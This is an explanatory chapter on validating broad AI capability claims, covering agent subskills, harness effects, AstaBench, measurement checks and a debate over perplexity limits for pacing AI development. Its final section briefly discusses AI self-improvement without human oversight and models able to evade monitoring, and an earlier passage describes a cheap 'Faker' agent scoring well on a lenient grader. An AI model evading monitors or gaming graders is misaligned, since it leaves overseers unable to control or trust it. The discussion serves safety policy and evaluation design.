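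| Subskill | A failure in CoreCraft | An item that isolates the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-4o looked for high-priority tickets by entering "high" as their status | The agent gets the steps in plain words and only has to make the calls |
| Planning | Mistral Medium searched the orders without first looking up the product's ID | The agent lists the steps in order, and a script makes the calls |
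| Adaptability | Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for "Vortex Labs", missed the entries under "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards | The agent takes over just after a search has wrongly found nothing |
| Groundedness | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from 2024, although its instructions gave the year as 2025 | The agent answers questions about a long record in which some facts change |
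| Common sense | GPT-5 didn't classify a refund request as a return, although the customer mentioned that the package had arrived | The agent gets all the relevant tickets and only has to sort them |

A reflective lower level is plausible for tool use, since an agent that reads tool descriptions carefully should do better with any tool. It's less plausible for common sense. GPT-5 also tried to change the name on an account when the customer had only meant to identify herself, and noticing what she meant may take a different ability from recognising a return. Ritchie and colleagues want to find out whether common sense breaks down into smaller skills, and correlations among a varied set of common-sense items would help to show this.

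The upper level is formative because, as in the running example, the skills make up agentic capability by definition. The failure pattern doesn't settle whether a general factor also exists. If all five skills depended on one ability and differed only in how much of it they required, weak models would fail at the easy skills and strong models only at the hard ones. Ritchie and colleagues saw roughly this pattern, but separate skills could produce it too.

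### Do the higher skills depend on the lower ones?

Arranging skills in levels suggests that the higher ones rest on the lower ones. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea explicit in a taxonomy of 14 domains and 91 subskills. The Primitive layer contains perception, attention and memory. The Constructed layer contains reasoning, emotion, theory of mind and two kinds of language skill. The Integrative layer, which is supposed to coordinate the rest, contains planning, creativity, metacognition, and social, cultural and moral skills.

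Planning ranks differently in the two schemes. It is one step above tool use in the CoreCraft hierarchy but in the top layer of the taxonomy. Part of the difference is in terminology, since Fang and colleagues count monitoring the outcome and revising the plan as planning, while Ritchie and colleagues call that adaptability. An evaluator who measured both planning as Fang and colleagues define it and adaptability as Ritchie and colleagues define it would count the same skill twice.

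The schemes also rest on different evidence. Ritchie and colleagues looked at where models failed. Fang and colleagues relied on the order in which abilities develop in people and on which abilities seem to depend on others. They acknowledge that this does not independently validate the dependencies. The observation they start from also gives a reason for doubt, since language models can do well at difficult multi-step reasoning and still make mistakes in counting, which would be unexpected if their abilities strictly followed a human-style order.

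Fang and colleagues used the taxonomy to label 15,934 research papers. In a check on 50 papers, two experts agreed fairly well about the domains (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Papers that studied reasoning also studied planning about 1.5 times as often as chance would predict. This describes what researchers study together, so it doesn't show that planning depends on reasoning. To test a dependency, they recommend experiments such as training a lower skill and checking whether the higher one improves. A good control would be a model that gets the same amount of unrelated training.

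The labels are more useful for finding gaps in the available items. Of the papers on attention, 99.3% study selective attention and 21.9% study sustained attention. An evaluator who collected items from this literature would have many on ignoring distractions but few on staying focused on what matters over a long task, though agents need both skills equally.

### Why a fixed weight fails

Earlier sections compared the average of several skills with their product. The product gives the success rate on tasks that need all of them. In CoreCraft, however, one skill can sometimes repair the failure of another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for a customer with an email address it had made up, got no result, and then found the customer another way. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that adaptability can partly compensate for lapses in groundedness.

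A simple formula for this kind of task is

P = t·p·c·[g + (1 − g)·a]

where t, p and c are the chances that tool use, planning and common sense suffice, and g is the chance that the agent stays grounded. If it doesn't, it still has a chance a of noticing and correcting the slip. (This leaves out everything else adaptability does.)

Suppose t = 0.95, p = 0.9 and c = 0.7. If groundedness is 0.8, raising adaptability from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the success rate from 53.9% to 57.5%. If groundedness is 0.95, the same improvement increases it only from 58.4% to 59.3%. The gain is four times as large for the less grounded agent, but a composite with equal weights would rise by 0.06 for both.

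When a task requires every skill, taking logarithms solves the problem, because the logarithm of a product is a sum: log P = log t + log p + log c + log g. An evaluator could build an ordinary weighted composite from the logarithms of the success rates. But the logarithm of the term in square brackets doesn't split into a sum, so no set of fixed weights describes skills that can substitute for each other. The evaluator can still define agentic capability as a weighted sum, but shouldn't expect it to predict how many tasks an agent will finish.

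### The harness is part of what the test measures

Every AI evaluation produces a table in which each row is a test subject and each column is an item. *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that the subject in an agent test is a combination of a model and a scaffold, or harness. If the scaffold affects the scores, an estimate of the model's ability partly reflects the scaffold.

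The size of this effect varies a great deal. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Bench*, gave agents 60 research projects from 11 scientific fields and ran five of the models in two harnesses each. These are their overall scores out of 100:

| Model | In Claude Code | In another harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 27.34 | 19.72 (Kimi Code) | 7.62 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 23.25 | 16.17 (MiMo Code) | 7.08 |
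| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.98 | 21.63 (OpenHands) | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.90 | 30.60 (OpenHands) | 1.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.09 | 36.22 (Kimi Code) | 0.87 |

A harness can add more points to one model than to another, so running all the models in the same harness doesn't ensure a fair comparison. Kimi K2.7 scores nearly 8 points higher in Claude Code than in Kimi Code, while Kimi K3 scores less than 1 point higher. The choice of harness can even change how models rank. Kimi K2.7 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro by 2.4 points when both run in Claude Code, but loses by 1.9 points when each runs in its other harness.

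In the two-level model, the harness affects the subskills. A rule that retries failed commands improves error recovery, and a file of notes improves groundedness. These improvements should count when scoring a complete system. To rate the model alone, the evaluator should test it in several harnesses and report the average and spread of its scores. Using one common harness takes less work, but it favours the models that suit that harness.

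### Building scientific capability from AstaBench

AstaBench, a set of tests from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), comes close to a ready-made two-level construct for science. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 benchmarks with more than 2,400 problems in four categories. The overall score is the plain average of the four category scores. Within each category, the benchmarks have equal weight, except that two built from the same biology questions count half each.

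| Category (25% each) | What the agent does | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Literature understanding | Finds papers, answers questions with citations, fills in tables that compare papers | 6.25% each for three benchmarks, 3.1% each for the two biology ones |
| Code and execution | Runs code from research papers, reproduces results, completes data science code | 8.3% each for three benchmarks |
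| Data analysis | Finds a hypothesis that a dataset supports | 25% for one benchmark, DiscoveryBench |
| End-to-end discovery | Takes a research question through experiments to a written report | 12.5% each for E2E-Bench and E2E-Bench-Hard |

The grouping determines most of these weights. DiscoveryBench gets a quarter of the total because it is the only benchmark in its category. One of its 239 test problems counts about as much as eleven of the 900 in DS-1000, the benchmark for data science code.

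An evaluator could make the construct cleaner by defining scientific capability as how well a system answers research questions that need only a computer. The subskills would be literature work, coding and data analysis. The evaluator would exclude end-to-end discovery because it already uses all three. Including it in the average would count coding twice, once in its own category and again in every end-to-end project.

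A formative upper level fits this definition, since models can score alike on one component and differently on another. In ReAct, a simple general-purpose harness, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored nearly the same for literature, at 36.5 and 36.2, but 50.5 and 22.4 for code. The definition also leaves a lot out. Bragg and colleagues point out that their end-to-end problems come with detailed instructions and so only weakly test ideas and planning. AstaBench does not test laboratory work or mathematical proof.

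The lower level needs more checking. If literature understanding is a single skill, models that write good answers to long research questions should also do well on multiple-choice questions about biology papers. For the nine models that ran in ReAct, the published scores on the two benchmarks correlate at only 0.32. This is largely due to GPT-5 mini, which scored 26.7 on the long answers and 74.7 on the multiple-choice questions. Without it, the correlation is 0.61. Nine models are too few to decide whether literature work is one skill or two, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that it is one.

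### How component scores relate to finished research

Bragg and colleagues tested 17 general agents in every category, nine using the ReAct harness and eight using Smolagents Coder. Across these agents, the average of the three component categories correlates at 0.76 with the end-to-end score, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance in that score. Judging by the published confidence intervals, chance in which problems were included accounts for only about 2%, so most of the rest must come from something else.

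Two ReAct agents, one using Claude Sonnet 4 and the other GPT-5 mini, averaged 38.3 and 38.0 on the components but scored 45.7 and 12.6 end to end. The grader for the end-to-end tasks was a Claude model, which may have helped Claude Sonnet 4, though probably not by 33 points. The gap is smaller in AstaBench's overall averages, 40.1 and 31.6, which don't show where it comes from.

The same split appeared with newer models. In April 2026, according to Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, at 58.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% but was ahead in all three component categories. Since the overall score is an average of four categories, Opus 4.7 must have led by more than 20 points in the fourth, end-to-end discovery. Ai2 concludes that strength in the components does not automatically carry over to complete research projects.

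Part of the explanation is that the chance of failure accumulates over the steps of a project. The best agents in the original tests completed about 70% of the steps. If a project has ten steps and success on each is independent, the chance of completing all of them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In practice, no agent completed more than 5% of projects in full. Research steps also depend on one another, so an error in the data can ruin everything that follows. Ai2 calls E2E-Bench a "decathlon", but it differs from a real one in this respect, because a decathlete who fails at the pole vault keeps the points from the other nine events.

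End-to-end scores also have problems, particularly when the grader gives credit for separate steps. A baseline agent named Faker, which cost less than three cents a problem, scored 39.2 on E2E-Bench, while GPT-5 in ReAct scored 30.0. For the April update, Ai2 switched to a stricter grader that penalises made-up results and placeholder code more reliably.

### Where to put the skill of combining skills

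An agent can be good at finding papers, writing code and analysing data, and still keep reading when it should run the experiment, or miss a contradiction between its results and the paper it started from. None of the three subskills includes coordination, so a composite of them leaves it out whatever the weights. The evaluator can add coordination as a fourth subskill, leave it in the disturbance ζ, or measure end-to-end performance separately.

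Treating coordination as another subskill keeps the construct an ordinary composite, but coordination then needs items that don't also test the other skills. For example, evaluators could give the agent a correct literature summary, working code and a finished analysis that disagrees with the summary, and ask it what to do next.

ASI-Bench comes close to measuring such a skill by running the same projects with less and less guidance. The average score across 18 combinations of model and harness was 50.91 when agents got a complete procedure, 29.10 when they got only the name of the method, and 26.62 when they had to choose the method themselves. Adding irrelevant information made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble turning a method into a full procedure than choosing the method.

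The share of the fully guided score that an agent keeps without guidance could serve as a rough measure of coordination. The average agent kept 52%. With a full procedure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (at its highest setting) scored almost the same, at 72.29 and 71.78. Without one, Opus 5 kept 56% of its score and GPT-5.6 Sol kept 72%. This suggests that following a procedure and creating one are different skills, although Zhou and colleagues ran Opus 5 only once. The measure also depends on knowledge, because the full procedure includes equations and parameter values. An agent that organises the work well may still lose points because it doesn't know them.

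A weighted sum would also still give an agent credit for coordinating work that it can't do.

**Coordination as part of the disturbance.** The evaluator predicts end-to-end performance from the component scores and treats the rest as ζ. This requires no new items, but ζ includes everything the components miss, so it can be a misleading measure of coordination. In AstaBench, a good part of what looks like skill at coordination comes from the harness. If we fit a straight line to the 17 agents, those in Smolagents Coder score 6.7 points above it on average, and those in ReAct score 6.0 points below it.

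GPT-5 is an extreme case. It scored lower with Smolagents Coder than with ReAct in all three component categories, dropping from 55.0 to 30.9 for code, but its end-to-end score rose from 36.1 to 46.5. That gain came entirely from E2E-Bench, where its score rose from 30.0 to 62.8, while its score on E2E-Bench-Hard fell from 42.1 to 30.3. Because the disturbance changes sign between two benchmarks of the same kind, it can't be a stable skill of the model.

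The relationship between component and end-to-end scores could also be nonlinear. If finishing a project requires all the components, end-to-end scores should stay near zero until the components are fairly good and then climb quickly. The gap between that curve and the straight line would become part of ζ.

**A separate end-to-end measure.** The evaluator reports the component and end-to-end scores side by side without combining them. Claude Sonnet 4 gets 38 on the components and 46 end to end, while GPT-5 mini gets 38 and 13. Google DeepMind's framework treats problem solving the same way, testing it directly. The end-to-end score includes coordination without anyone having to define it, and requires no assumption about how the skills combine. But it doesn't show why a model failed, and it applies only to the kind of project and the harness tested.

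For most purposes, the separate measure is the best choice. Someone who wants to know whether a system can do research should look at its finished research and use the component scores to find out what went wrong. Coordination should be added to the subskills once there are items that measure it consistently across projects. The disturbance is a useful sign that the list of subskills is incomplete, but it's a poor estimate of any particular skill.

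### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

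The proof is clearly evidence of scientific capability in some sense. But whether it is also evidence about an AI system's ability to plan a laboratory experiment depends on how we model scientific capability.

Suppose a general factor g causes both proving skill and laboratory skill, each with a κ of 0.77. If the proof puts Claude's proving skill 3 standard deviations above the average for current models, the best estimate of its laboratory skill is 0.77 × 0.77 × 3, or about 1.8 standard deviations above average. A proof in number theory would then be strong evidence about laboratory skill.

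If scientific capability is instead a composite of five equally weighted skills, including proving, the same feat raises the composite by 3/5, or 0.6. The estimate of laboratory skill doesn't change. Under a definition like AstaBench's, which doesn't include proofs, the composite doesn't change either.

A formative model allows the skills to correlate. If proving and laboratory scores correlated at 0.6 across past AI models, using that correlation to predict laboratory skill would give the same 1.8. But the prediction would require data on laboratory work, because it would not follow from the definition of scientific capability. It would also fail if the latest improvement came from something that affects only proofs.

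That possibility weakens the inference under the causal model too. Developers can train a model on mathematics with a proof checker that marks every attempt, and this may raise proving skill directly without raising g. If this lowered proving's κ to 0.4, the estimate for laboratory skill would fall from 1.8 to 0.9 standard deviations.

Many reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis assumed that AI progress in mathematics and in other areas has a common cause. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". A canary is useful in a mine because the same gas reaches the bird and the miners. If progress in mathematics had separate causes, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a poor warning of progress in other areas.

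For Yudkowsky, the common cause is the methods behind the proof, which he expects to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. This is narrower than a general factor for all of science. It implies large gains where a computer can check the work quickly, as in programming, and smaller ones where a test requires growing cells for weeks. The mathematician Alpöge expressed a broader hope, for "one dawn across science of something far greater", in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

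Scientists who run experiments have reason to ask for more evidence. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026), a neuroscientist's reaction, contrasts mathematical proof with "the empirical world of evidence, experiments, and data". A proof is correct if every step follows from the last, and Lean can check that. An experiment with sound logic can still mislead because of a contaminated sample, which no program can rule out in the same way.

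The harness problem applies here too. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with an expert mathematician and a proof checker, so the feat doesn't directly measure what Claude can do alone. To learn about its skill at laboratory work, an evaluator could ask the same model, without the mathematician, to correct faulty experimental designs and explain contradictory measurements. High scores would fit the causal model's prediction, but they would also fit a formative model in which developers had trained both skills. Ordinary scores from a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would be harder to reconcile with a strong general factor.

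## Validating a broad capability claim level by level

A claim about agentic capability can fail at the definition, the test items, the subskills or the way the subskills are combined. An evaluator should check these in that order, because an error at one level undermines every level that depends on it.

### The definition

The first of MacKenzie and colleagues' ten steps for building a scale is to write down what the construct means. In their experience, researchers often neglect this step by treating a name as a definition. In the running example, "agentic capability" is only a name, and a usable definition would be how well a system uses tools to finish multi-step office work overnight with nobody checking the steps. If two colleagues who read the definition can't agree on whether a given task belongs, the evaluator should not go further, because no later result could be evidence for or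 against the claim.

AI benchmarks do fairly well on this step and worse on the later ones. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, though close to half of the definitions concerned contested concepts. The reviewers classified 36.5% of the measured concepts as single wholes and 61.2% as composites, such as "agentic capabilities", which included recognising a user's intent and producing structured output.

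The reviewers also recorded whether each benchmark measured the parts separately. They answered yes 261 times, no 46 times and "not applicable" 144 times. Separate scoring seems to be common, but the exact share is unclear because these answers don't quite match the 278 targets the reviewers had called composite. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests of their scores, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses many tests that AI companies publish themselves.

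Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure nothing else.
3. Choose representative tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Compare models statistically.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity.

Under the first, they want benchmark designers to identify any sub-components and measure each one separately. Their checklist doesn't cover how to weight them, which a two-level claim also requires.

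### Checks on the subskills

**Do the items measure the same skill?** MacKenzie and colleagues recommend that each item share more than half of its variance with its skill, and that each set of items have a reliability above 0.70. The planning items in the worked example have loadings of 0.7, so each shares 49% of its variance with the skill and narrowly misses the first threshold. Four of them together have a reliability of 0.79, which passes the second. Reliability matters more here because the evaluator publishes the subskill score, not the item scores. An item that correlates weakly with all the others is probably a bad item, and if the items split into clusters, the subskill is probably two skills.

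**Are the subskills distinct?** A common test checks whether the average share of variance that items have in common with their own skill is larger than the squared correlation between the two skills. With loadings of 0.7, that share is 0.49, so two skills that correlate at 0.6 pass (0.36) and two that correlate at 0.8 fail (0.64). Items with loadings of 0.85 would raise the share to 0.72 and the second pair would pass, so a failure may only mean that the items are too weak to separate the skills. If better items don't help, the evaluator should merge the two skills, because keeping both would count nearly the same skill twice.

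An experiment gives stronger evidence. MacKenzie and colleagues recommend changing something that should affect the construct and checking whether the scores change. When the top level is formative, they recommend doing this separately for each subskill. For example, an AI developer could train a copy of a model on failed commands, then check that its error recovery score rises and its planning score doesn't. If both rise equally, either the tests overlap or the training taught the model something broader.

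**Do the items work alike for every model and harness?** Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, write the score on item i as

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + ε_i

where θ_i is the model's underlying level on that item and ε_i is random error. The three terms between them are shifts due to the item's wording, the model's settings and the context, such as the system prompt. These shifts are systematic, so averaging over more runs in the same conditions doesn't remove them.

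The evaluator can look for items that favour one family of models by comparing models with similar scores on the other planning items. Suppose models from two developers both average 70% on those items, but one developer's models pass the errands puzzle 85% of the time and the other's 55%. The puzzle then measures something besides planning, perhaps memory of a leaked answer, and needs replacing. This comparison can't detect a shift that affects every item equally, such as one caused by a harness that suits one family, because the scores used for matching shift too. The evaluator has to run the same models in several harnesses to detect such a shift. If the scores change a lot, the claim holds only for the harnesses tested.

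Required output formats can cause the same problem. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON. They suggest testing the ability to produce that format separately and allowing retries.

### Checks on the combination

No statistic can settle whether the list of subskills covers the capability's definition. One practical way to check is to collect failed overnight jobs and have people who know the work assign each failure to a subskill. If 9 of 40 failures happened because the agent lost track of its goal, and none of the three subskills includes keeping track of the goal, the evaluator has to add a subskill or narrow the definition.

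**Does each subskill add something?** MacKenzie and colleagues measure a subskill's contribution by how much of the construct's variance it accounts for beyond the other subskills. Suppose again that tool use and planning correlate at 0.7, error recovery correlates at 0.1 with each, and all three have equal weight. Error recovery then accounts for 21% of the composite's variance beyond the other two, while tool use and planning each account for 11%.

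To detect redundancy, they use the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a subskill's variance that the other subskills explain. They consider dropping a subskill only if its factor exceeds 10, it has no significant relationship with the construct, and the remaining subskills still cover the definition. They expect the last condition to be met rarely. With only two subskills, a factor of 10 means a correlation of about 0.95. Measurement error can hide this redundancy. If the true skills correlate at 0.95 and each score has a reliability of 0.79, the scores correlate at only 0.75 and the factor is 2.3. The evaluator should therefore correct the correlations for unreliability before computing the factor.

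Another of their thresholds fits formative composites poorly. It requires the subskills to share, on average, more than half of their variance with the construct. For m uncorrelated subskills with equal weights and variances, the average share is 1/m, so three such legitimate subskills average 33% and fail.

**Do the conclusions hold under other weights?** Suppose agent A scores 82 on tool use, 71 on planning and 48 on error recovery, and agent B scores 60, 62 and 70. If error recovery has weight e and the other two skills share the rest equally, A's total is 76.5 − 28.5e and B's is 61 + 9e. A leads when e is below about 0.41, and B leads above that. An evaluator who considers any e from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable for unattended work should publish this crossing point with the ranking, because either agent could lead within that range.

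An evaluator can check whether the composite agrees with an independent end-to-end measure. One candidate is METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Agreement is weak evidence if both measures simply rise with time, so the composite should predict end-to-end results better than release date alone does, including for models that weren't used to choose the weights. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of forecasting agents' benchmark scores, some of which used a composite of other benchmarks as an intermediate step. An evaluator could similarly set the weights using older models and test the composite on newer ones, alongside predictive tests like Zhu's.

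If the two measures disagree, the fault may lie in the list of subskills, the weights, the assumption that skills simply add up, or the end-to-end test. The quickest way to find out which is probably to read the transcripts of agents that score high on the subskills but complete few tasks.

### Which checks need many independent test takers

MacKenzie and colleagues wrote for researchers who can survey hundreds of unrelated people, but AI evaluators may have a few dozen models, many of them built by the same companies and trained on similar data.

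| Check | What it assumes | Use with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square tests of fit, and of extra direct effects | A large sample of independent respondents | Treat the p-values as rough |
| Significance of loadings and estimated weights | Independent respondents | Expect the usual intervals to be too narrow |
| Bootstrap intervals, from repeated resampling | Independent draws | Resample whole model families |
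| Redundancy and unique contributions | Stable correlations | Report them with wide intervals |
| Changing one subskill by experiment | Enough items and runs | Works well, since developers can copy and rerun a model |
| Coverage of the definition | Expert judgement | Unaffected by the number of models |

Suppose six developers each contribute six models, and differences between developers account for 70% of the variance in each of two subskill scores. A standard approximation divides the sample size of 36 by 1 + 5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 3.45, which leaves the equivalent of about ten independent models. A correlation of 0.6 between the two scores then has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.9, compared with 0.34 to 0.78 for 36 independent models.

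Sarstedt and colleagues explain how to validate reflective-formative constructs with partial least squares, and illustrate the method with a model of corporate reputation. Their approach has the same difficulty if the evaluator estimates the subskill weights from a few related AI models. Fixing the weights in the capability's definition avoids this difficulty, but the correlations among the subskills remain uncertain.

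### Nomological networks and theories of capability

Philosophers and AI researchers also disagree about what a capability score has to be validated against. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends a 1955 proposal by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network. Such a network is a web of expected relations among constructs and observable results. Freiesleben prefers this to the view that a construct must exist and cause the scores, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute.

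In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers specify the network, build a benchmark for each narrow task, and define the capability score as a weighted average of the task scores. They then check how that score correlates with other capabilities. Reasoning, for example, should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If the data don't match these expectations, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate them properly.

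Only some of these correlations are fair tests of a construct that is formative at the top. If reasoning and working memory are both components of a formative general intelligence, a system with very high reasoning and very low working memory is strong in one and weak in the other, though Freiesleben treats this combination as a conflict between theory and data. The useful predictions concern things outside the composite. For instance, an agentic composite designed for unattended work should predict success in overnight jobs better than success in supervised ones. In the earlier example, it correlated at 0.73 with overnight success and 0.67 with supervised success. This is the predicted order, but 36 models are too few to reliably detect such a small difference.

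Jo and Wilson start instead with a theory of capability, meaning an account of how a capability produces answers. One such theory treats capability as average accuracy, and another treats it as a hidden ability. Others assume separate skills. An item may require all of its skills or any one of them, and some skills may depend on others. The choice of theory can change the subskill scores. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, including film recommendation. When they added world knowledge to the assumed skills and let it influence social reasoning, their estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, because missing knowledge could now explain some of the failures.

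One proposal is an Evaluation Card on which evaluators explain what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they held fixed or averaged over, and whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories. For a formative top level, the explanation of what a higher score means has to include the weights and the reason for them, and the entry on other theories should include other weights and other ways of combining the skills. The card is most useful for the lower level, where evaluators infer skills from answers. A nomological network is more useful for the upper level, provided it doesn't require the components to correlate.

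### A completed claim for the running example

Here is what an evaluator might publish about agent A. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and harness | Agent A, averaged over three named harnesses, five runs per item |
| Definition | How well the system finishes multi-step office work with tools, overnight, with nobody checking the steps |
| Subskill scores (95% intervals) | Tool use 82 ± 4, planning 71 ± 5, error recovery 48 ± 8 |
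| Weights and reason | 25%, 25% and 50%, because nobody is there to correct mistakes |
| Agentic capability | 62 ± 4 |
| Range under other weights | 59 to 65 if error recovery counts for 40% to 60%; 67 with equal weights |
| End-to-end result | 14 of 40 overnight jobs completed, or 35% (interval 22% to 50%) |
| Inferences not licensed | That A completes 62% of jobs, performs as well in other harnesses, or is worse than B overnight |

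The interval for the total assumes that the errors in the three subskill scores are independent. Most of its width comes from error recovery, so adding error recovery items would narrow it most. Agent B's total is 65.5 with the same weights, but if B's score is equally precise, the 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

A current policy dispute shows how the procedure applies to a single number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare AI developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*), and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI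 reached a set milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model assigns a probability p_n to each actual next word fragment, given the text before it. Over N fragments,

loss = −(1/N)·Σ log p_n, and perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

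A limit on capability needs a definition of which capability is dangerous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, names AI improving itself without human oversight as one concern. Predicting code well is at most one part of such self-improvement, and the monitoring milestone needs its own definition and tests.

**Comparability.** The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI and 0.8 at Anthropic needn't mean the same thing. Rates of improvement may not be comparable either, because the same improvement could change loss more on one company's code than on another's. A ratio of rates within one company is safer, because doubling every loss would leave it unchanged. *Interpreting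 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. To set a common limit, an outside evaluator would need to test every company's models on the same secret text and score them per character, because companies divide text into fragments differently.

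**Coverage.** This is where perplexity fails most clearly as a summary of capability. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
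| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so no formula based on loss alone could give them different scores. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but ranks third on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140.

The table somewhat exaggerates the problem because its losses span only 0.028, whereas loss fell by about 0.23 from GPT-3.5 to the models behind the mathematical results. Loss may track capability much better over that wider range. The index uses the Epoch AI method described earlier, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but it isn't a neutral ground truth because some of its benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss changed little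 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of great progress.

Pachocki has a possible reply. He argues that the various methods used in AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On that view, prediction resembles a general factor, and loss measures a model's potential more than its current performance. GPT-4.5 might then be a strong base model that later training hadn't fully exploited. Developers could test this by applying the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses. If the models with lower loss consistently ended up more capable, a limit on loss would restrict something important, unless more reinforcement learning could close the gap.

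Using perplexity alone gives every other ingredient a weight of zero. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure, since a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none and could be part of a good set of limits.

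Pachocki's proposal already allows for other measurements, so the two companies differ less than the dispute suggests. According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies shouldn't average these into one score, because a model that was very good at evading monitors could then stay under the limit if it was mediocre at research. Each measure needs its own limit, and crossing any one should trigger a pause.
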